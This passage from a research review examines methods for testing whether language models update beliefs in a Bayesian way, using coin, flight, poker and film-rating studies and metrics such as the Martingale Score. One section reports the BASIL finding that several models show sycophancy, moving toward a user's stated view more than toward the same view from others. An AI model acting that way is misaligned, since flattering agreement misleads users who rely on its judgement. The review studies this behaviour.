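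Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers, so the researchers also altered the activations to resemble those of a model that had seen a user with, for example, a strong preference for short flights. If the model uses this belief, its recommendation should change when the assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on the assistant's recommendations behaved correctly 77% of the time, averaged equally over the two kinds of case. The oracle-taught model did so 52% of the time, and a model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

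To find the source of the remaining errors, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the assistant's own formula for choosing a flight to the beliefs that the probes had recovered. Agreement with the assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model, but from 69% to 78% for the oracle-taught one. The Bayesian-taught model was therefore already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs. Linear probes may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the model's actual beliefs could be better than the recovered ones.

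The results also cover only one highly structured task and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Altering the beliefs worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma, and had almost no effect in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The training examples contained the assistant's recommendations but not its probabilities, so agreement with the recommendations does not show that a model's probabilities are right. On average, the Bayesian-taught Gemma gave the flight it recommended a probability of 0.74, while the assistant gave its own recommendation 0.46. The 0.46 comes from a formula that converts differences in expected utility into choice probabilities, with an adjustable setting for how decisive the choice is. Because this is different from the posterior probability that the user wants that flight, the gap does not show that Gemma is too extreme. The assistant's recommendation is right 81% of the time in the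 last round, so a probability of 0.74 could be quite reasonable.

### Solving an exercise or holding a belief

A prompt might describe a coin with a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, and ask for the posterior. A model that answers "Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.667" has solved the exercise, but it may not hold the corresponding belief. To hold that belief in a sense that an experiment can test, the model would also have to act on it when nobody asks for a probability, and revise it by the right amount when new tosses arrive.

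The ProteinWorld results show how the model does on exercises, which is different from testing what it believes. After every experiment, the prompt repeated the description of the world, the original prior and all the results so far, so the model could work out each posterior from the beginning without carrying the previous one forward. The flight task comes closer to testing a belief because the model has to act on the evidence without stating a probability, although the prompt still tells it to work out the user's preferences.

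A stricter test would give the model evidence without pointing it out. A long document about something else could mention the ten tosses in passing, along with the fact that the coin came from a machine whose coins are equally likely to have any rate of heads. Much later, the model would have to decide whether to buy tickets that pay a dollar if the next toss lands heads. If it is trying to make money and uses the tosses correctly, it should buy at any price below 66.7 cents. The document could then mention three more tosses, all tails, which should lower the limit to 53.3 cents.

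A second coin with 70 heads in 100 tosses would test whether the model had remembered more than a rough figure of 70%. The limit for that coin should start at 69.6 cents and fall only to 67.6 cents after three tails. A model that remembered only the rough figure would lower the limits for both coins by the same amount.

| | Price limit before | Price limit after three tails |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 66.7 cents | 53.3 cents |
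| 70 heads in 100 | 69.6 cents | 67.6 cents |

The same model should also answer a direct question about the posterior. If it answers correctly but its purchases ignore the tosses, it can calculate the posterior but does not use it unprompted. If its purchases are right but its stated probability is wrong, as can happen after training on decisions alone, the problem is in how it reports its estimate.

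A model that reasons could still pass by finding the tosses in the document and applying the formula when it sees the ticket. To test whether it formed the belief earlier, an experimenter would have to switch off reasoning and block access to the tosses after the model has read them. When Li and colleagues hid most of a record from Llama-3.1-8B in this way, most of the tosses' effect on its prediction disappeared.

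Tsvilodub and colleagues found a related pattern in the flight task when they restricted which earlier parts of the conversation the Bayesian-taught model could use. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56% when information could pass only from one round to the next, as it would with a running posterior, but only to 68% when the final recommendation could use all the earlier rounds directly. The model therefore seems to depend more on going back to the evidence than on keeping an up-to-date belief, although the difference was smaller in Llama and Qwen.

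A model can reasonably go back to the evidence for each estimate, as a careful doctor rereads a patient's notes instead of relying on last week's impression. If it recalculates correctly every time, it will give good advice. But it might not recalculate when it needs to, or the evidence might no longer be in its context. For example, a model working as a research assistant could compute an exact posterior on request but still choose its next experiment without using it.

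## Is the analytic posterior the right standard for a language model?

The analytic posterior, which an experimenter calculates from a formula, is the right standard when the model has all the information used in the calculation. Many experiments don't meet this condition, because the model may start from a different prior, lack some of the information, or have good reason to doubt the evidence. Some researchers therefore compare a model's estimates with its own stated beliefs, or examine only how its estimates change over time. These methods need fewer assumptions, but a model can do well on them and still be wrong about the world.

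### The same answer under different priors

Suppose a model is given seven heads in ten tosses and estimates the coin's rate of heads at 0.55. The table gives the extremity score of that estimate, measured from 0.5, under four priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Score of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| Beta(5, 5) | Beta(12, 8) | 0.600 | 0.32 |
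| Beta(15, 15) | Beta(22, 18) | 0.550 | 0.50 |
| Beta(50, 50) | Beta(57, 53) | 0.518 | 0.75 |

The answer of 0.55 is conservative under a uniform prior, exactly right under a Beta(15, 15) prior, and too extreme under a Beta(50, 50) prior. Beta(50, 50) is the belief of someone who started with a uniform prior and has already seen 49 heads and 49 tails.

The wording of a prompt rarely settles which prior is appropriate. In their main coin test, Samanta and colleagues told the models that the coin had "an unknown bias" and calculated the reference from a uniform prior. But someone who doesn't know a coin's bias may still think a rate of 50% is more likely than a rate of 5%. Another version of their prompt describes the coin as fair. A model that takes this as given should answer 0.5 after any sequence of flips, so a reference based on a uniform prior would be wrong for that version.

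The choice of prior matters even more if Gupta and colleagues are right that poor priors cause most of the errors in coin tests. An experimenter can avoid the problem by stating the prior in the prompt, or can report the scores under several priors to show how much they depend on that choice.

### Telling a strong prior from weak updating

A single answer of 0.55 could come from an exact Bayesian with a Beta(15, 15) prior, or from an observer who starts with a uniform prior but moves only 30% of the way from one half to the correct answer. Answers given after more tosses would distinguish the two.

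| Evidence | Uniform prior, exact updating | Beta(15, 15) prior, exact updating | Uniform prior, weak updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.559 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.560 |

The observer with the strong prior approaches 0.70, while the weak updater stays near 0.56 however many tosses there are.

An experimenter can also calculate the prior that an answer implies. With a Beta(s, s) prior and k heads in n tosses, the posterior mean is p = (s + k)/(2s + n). Solving for s gives

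s = (k − np) ÷ (2p − 1)

An answer of 0.55 after seven heads in ten tosses implies that s is 15. The weak updater's later answers imply that s is 120 after a hundred tosses and 1,170 after a thousand. A prior is fixed before the first toss, so an s that keeps growing indicates weak updating.

By the same formula, a prior of this kind cannot explain an answer more extreme than the observed share of heads, because it always pulls the answer toward one half. After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, an answer of 0.80 would require s = −1.67, but a Beta distribution's parameters must be positive. An expectation that coins are roughly fair might therefore explain some of the smaller models' caution in the test by Samanta and colleagues, but not the larger models' overshooting.

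Other priors could explain an overshoot after a few tosses. An observer who thinks that nearly all coins land heads either 10% or 90% of the time should answer about 0.90 after seven heads in ten tosses. But seventy heads in a hundred tosses are more than four million times as likely if the coin lands heads 70% of the time as they are if it lands heads 90% of the time. After those hundred tosses, the observer's answer should be close to 0.70, unless they had almost ruled out rates near 70% in advance.

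### Information that only the reference uses

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models could infer a film viewer's type from up to 50 ratings. They derived four types from a public database of film ratings and gave the models the frequency of each type (about 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%). In the main experiment, they replaced titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14" and "Feature D" to stop the models from using information about films learned in training.

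The reference posterior used the full distribution of ratings for each film and type, that is, the share of viewers who gave it one star, two stars and so on. The models saw only the average. Suppose Type 1 viewers give a film 3.4 stars on average, Type 2 viewers give it 1.8, and a new viewer gives it two. The averages are compatible with very different conclusions:

- If 5% of Type 1 viewers give the film two stars, 50% give three and 45% give four, while 25% of Type 2 viewers give one star, 70% give two and 5% give three, the rating favours Type 2 by 14 to 1.
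- If 80% of Type 2 viewers give one star and 20% give five, their average is still 1.8, but a two-star rating rules Type 2 out.

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the reference has strictly more information than the models, and they treat it as an upper bound. The difference is larger in the second part of the task, predicting the viewer's rating of a new film. The researchers left that film out of the profiles so that the models could not look up the answer. The models therefore had to guess from the film's feature labels, while the reference used the film's full rating distribution for every type.

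The next table gives the average total variation distance from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Viewer's type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally closer to the reference on the viewer's type but farther from it on the rating. Missing information alone does not explain this pattern, because all seven models lacked the same information. The larger models may have put most of their probability on a single best guess, as in other tests that ask for a prediction.

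The size of the distances is harder to interpret because even a perfect reasoner's estimates would differ somewhat from this reference. A second reference, calculated from the averages alone with a stated assumption about how ratings spread around them, would show how much of each distance comes from the missing information.

### What an opponent's bet is worth

Ilanyan and Jain compared Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs in poker with two references. One used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's actions, which requires an assumption about how the opponent plays.

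Suppose the cards alone give a 66% probability that the opponent has a very weak hand, and the opponent raises. If this opponent raises with 30% of weak hands and 90% of better ones, the probability falls to 39%. If the opponent bluffs more often, raising with 80% of weak hands and the same 90% of better ones, the probability falls only to 63%. A language model whose estimate assumes frequent bluffing will therefore look conservative when compared with a posterior that assumes less bluffing.

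But a disagreement about the opponent can't easily account for all of the model's errors. Llama-3.1-70B gave the "trash" category of hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference. To lower the probability from 66% to 17%, a single action would have to be about nine and a half times as likely with a better hand as with a trash hand.

The study's other results also make it harder to call the model conservative. Although its beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only reference, its updates were three to six times too large and correlated only about 0.06 with the correct ones. Ilanyan and Jain describe updates that were nearly the same size however strong the evidence was. A model can make large updates in nearly arbitrary directions and still end up, on average, no closer to the better-informed reference.

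### Doubts about the source

The likelihood in a coin test assumes that the reported tosses are accurate. For the two coins that land heads 70% and 30% of the time, seven reported heads in ten tosses give the 70% coin a reference probability of 0.967. If a reader thinks that one report in five is wrong, they expect the 70% coin to be reported as heads 62% of the time and the 30% coin 38% of the time. Each surplus head then multiplies the odds by 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, instead of 2.33, and the reader's probability for the 70% coin is 0.876. The log-odds slope relative to the reference is 0.58.

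More tosses would not reveal the reason for this low slope, because doubt about the source weakens the evidence from every toss by the same factor. The experimenter would have to change the source, for example by saying that an error-free machine recorded the tosses, and see whether the slope rises.

Doubt and trust are especially hard to judge when the evidence is someone's opinion, because a model that moves toward a user's view may be flattering the user or treating the view as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by giving the model the same opinion once as the user's and once as an unnamed third party's, along with a control version that contains no opinion. Any extra movement when the opinion is the user's measures sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree with the user. They found such movement across several models in tasks about how conversations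 would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable.

The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third party. If the user might have witnessed the events, a larger shift could be justified.

### A posterior from the model's own figures

In tasks about morality or culture, nobody can supply a correct prior. Atwell and colleagues therefore ask the model for its prior probability of an outcome X and for the probability of the evidence E with and without X. They calculate the posterior that follows from these answers:

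P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

If a model assigns X a prior of 0.4, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, its posterior for X should be 0.24/0.36, or about 0.667. A stated posterior of 0.55 would be conservative relative to the model's own prior and likelihoods.

Sycophancy can cancel out another error in this comparison. If the same model raises its answer from 0.55 to 0.65 to agree with the user, sycophancy has moved the answer closer to the analytic posterior of 0.667. Atwell and colleagues call such cases right for the wrong reason, and found that the effect of sycophancy depended on whether a model otherwise updated too much or too little.

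A reference of this kind is also only as reliable as the figures used to compute it. Filbry and colleagues often found inconsistencies among probabilities from separate conversations. Even consistent figures can be false. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, for example, GPT-4o and Claude almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

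Imran and colleagues also test a model against its own likelihoods, but they calculate those likelihoods from token probabilities and look for a pattern across many updates. In their novelist category, for example, they measure how probable the model finds "My favourite author is Jane Austen" compared with the same sentence about Shakespeare, before and after the text includes evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers." They also measure how probable the model finds the evidence after the text has named each author.

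For two alternatives c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the updates are:

expected update = ln[P(x given c₁) ÷ P(x given c₂)]

observed update = ln[P(c₁ given x) ÷ P(c₂ given x)] − ln[P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

Suppose the model assigns the evidence four times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. The expected update is then ln 4, or 1.39. If the odds of Austen over Shakespeare only double, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69. Imran and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between expected and observed updates, over 6,460 combinations of alternatives, evidence and preceding conversation. Each cell below gives the coefficient for a smaller and then a larger pretrained-only model from the same family.

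| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Update slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14, 1.61 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 | 64%, 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21, 12.0 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 | 64%, 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67, 10.3 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 | 70%, 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24, 8.03 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 | 74%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09, 14.8 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 | 74%, 76% |

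The correlation coefficient rises with model size, but every slope is below one half, while exact updating would give a slope of 1. The correlation does not measure this shortfall. Even the largest models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

The low slopes may exaggerate how conservative the models were. The probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the expected updates. Because these are on the horizontal axis, the noise flattens the fitted line. If the noise is random, dividing the slope by the square of the correlation gives the highest true slope consistent with the result. For the larger model in each family, this upper limit is between 0.74 and 0.93, so noise could explain much of the shortfall from a slope of 1, but not all of it. Imran and colleagues suspect that the evidence phrases contributed to the low slopes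 because they were much less probable than the names, and the slope was lower for less probable evidence.

They considered measuring the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates instead. But a model that gave every token the same probability, whatever the text, would get a perfect score, because both updates would be zero. Making a model's probabilities more even could therefore improve this score without improving the model's reasoning.

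*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games, measuring both the beliefs that models state and those read from their internal activations. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as play went on. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple games, and by the third turn in a poker variant and a word game called The Chameleon. A coefficient from single updates, like those in the novelist test, may therefore overstate how coherent a model will be in a long interaction.

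### The information processing gap

The economist Arnold Zellner described Bayes' rule in 1988 as one of many possible "information processing rules", which turn a prior and some data into a new distribution. Zellner's measure compares the information that goes into a rule with the information that comes out. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives the formula, which for a new distribution q and an exact Bayesian posterior b is equal to

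KL(q ‖ b) = Σ q × ln(q/b)

By this measure, as *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) puts it, every rule other than Bayes' rule loses information.

The formula treats errors in the two directions unequally. In the example with two coins, where b is 0.967, an answer of 0.75 has a divergence of 0.318 and an answer of 1 has a divergence of only 0.033. In the opposite order, KL(b ‖ q), the divergences are 0.180 and infinity. An experimenter has to report which order was used, because the penalty for a model that jumps to certainty can be small in the first but is infinite in the second.

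Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, treat language models as information processing rules and call their deviation from Bayesian updating the information processing gap. They tried several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often performed better on the tasks than exact updating, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world were inaccurate.

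For example, suppose a model believes that each head multiplies the odds in favour of one coin by 9, when the true factor is 7/3. Starting from even odds, after two more heads than tails, exact updating on the model's own belief gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The correct probability is 0.845. If the model moves only half as far in log odds, it answers 0.90, which is incoherent but closer to the truth. Training this model to update exactly, without correcting its likelihoods, would make its answers less accurate.

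### Can beliefs be predicted in advance?

Some tests need neither an external posterior nor the model's likelihoods. They check the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian's expected belief after the next observation equals their current belief. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses, an observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.667. The next toss will change this to 0.692 if it is heads and 0.615 if it is tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average 0.667. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and notes that earlier experiments had found violations in language models.

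He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test of reasoning. They compare a model's belief before a step of reasoning with the change that follows, and fit a line across many questions:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief of 0.9 rises on average by 8 percentage points more per step than a belief of 0.1.

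They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, and used GPT-4o to estimate the belief expressed in each reasoning step. The questions concerned future events, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for future events and 0.103 for the debating forum. Across all setups, including debates between two copies of a model, a prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely lowered the average, from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in setups with scores farther from zero.

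A model can get a positive score by starting with a cautious 0.6 or 0.4 and reaching a well-supported 0.8 or 0.2 after thinking, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is biased toward its first estimate. The fall in forecasting accuracy is evidence against this explanation for the forecasting questions, but the same check isn't possible for the debating forum, where no correct answers are available.

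Excess movement, a statistic that the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed, is the sum of the squared changes in belief minus the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, it averages zero. Suppose a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and then to 0.9 again. The squared changes add up to 0.48 and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the excess is 0.32. One such sequence could occur by chance, but a positive average over many sequences is a sign of overreaction.

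### Overreaction in simulated experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied both statistics to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose successive batches of chemical or biological experiments and received the recorded results. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of the best combination.

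Random errors in these estimates would make even a perfect Bayesian look overreactive. An estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which gives a negative Martingale Score, and the errors also add spurious movement. If the noise has variance σ² and the true beliefs have variance V, a Bayesian's expected score is

−σ² ÷ (V + σ²)

With a standard deviation of 0.05 for the noise and 0.2 for the beliefs, this is −0.059. Akke and colleagues correct the score by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. They correct excess movement by estimating the contribution of noise and subtracting it. On a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, the corrections changed the Martingale Score from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

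After the corrections, all five models still overreacted to the results in all six datasets used for this analysis. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The corrections assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated from one step to the next, so they would not remove a persistent bias in GPT-5-mini's reading. However, the researchers got similar results when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices of experiments.

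This is compatible with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because their models reasoned without new outside evidence, while the models in the chemistry tasks received new data at every step. Noise probably doesn't explain the entrenchment, since it lowers the score and most of the scores were positive.

### Why these tests still depend on the prior

An observer who follows Bayes' rule exactly has changes in belief that average zero under the observer's own prior, but can still fail the Martingale Score test if that prior does not match the world. Suppose such an observer has a Beta(50, 50) prior, but the coins' rates of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After ten tosses of each coin, the observer's beliefs are too close to one half, and the next toss will tend to move them away from it. The expected Martingale Score for that toss is 0.074, which looks like entrenchment. If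 the observer instead has a uniform prior and the rates come from a Beta(50, 50) distribution, the expected score is −0.069, which looks like overreaction.

In the chemistry study, a mistaken belief about which ingredients work best could have had a similar effect. But the models also overreacted when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels such as types of car and animal, so poor chemical knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the overreaction.

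Each method therefore leaves some errors undetected.

| Method | An error it can miss, or mistake for another |
|---|---|
| Analytic posterior | A different prior or less information can look like poor updating |
| Posterior from the model's own figures | False priors and likelihoods |
| Bayesian Coherence Coefficient | Updates that are all too small or too large by the same factor |
| Information processing gap | False priors and likelihoods, and the direction of an error |
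| Martingale Score and excess movement | A model that ignores all evidence, since its beliefs never move |

Coherent predictions can also be poor. When coins' rates of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an observer with a uniform prior who has seen ten tosses predicts the next one with an average Brier score of 0.181. The observer with the Beta(50, 50) prior is just as coherent but scores 0.236, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering one half. To discover that the prior is wrong, an experimenter has to compare the predictions with the actual tosses or with a reference that describes the coins correctly.
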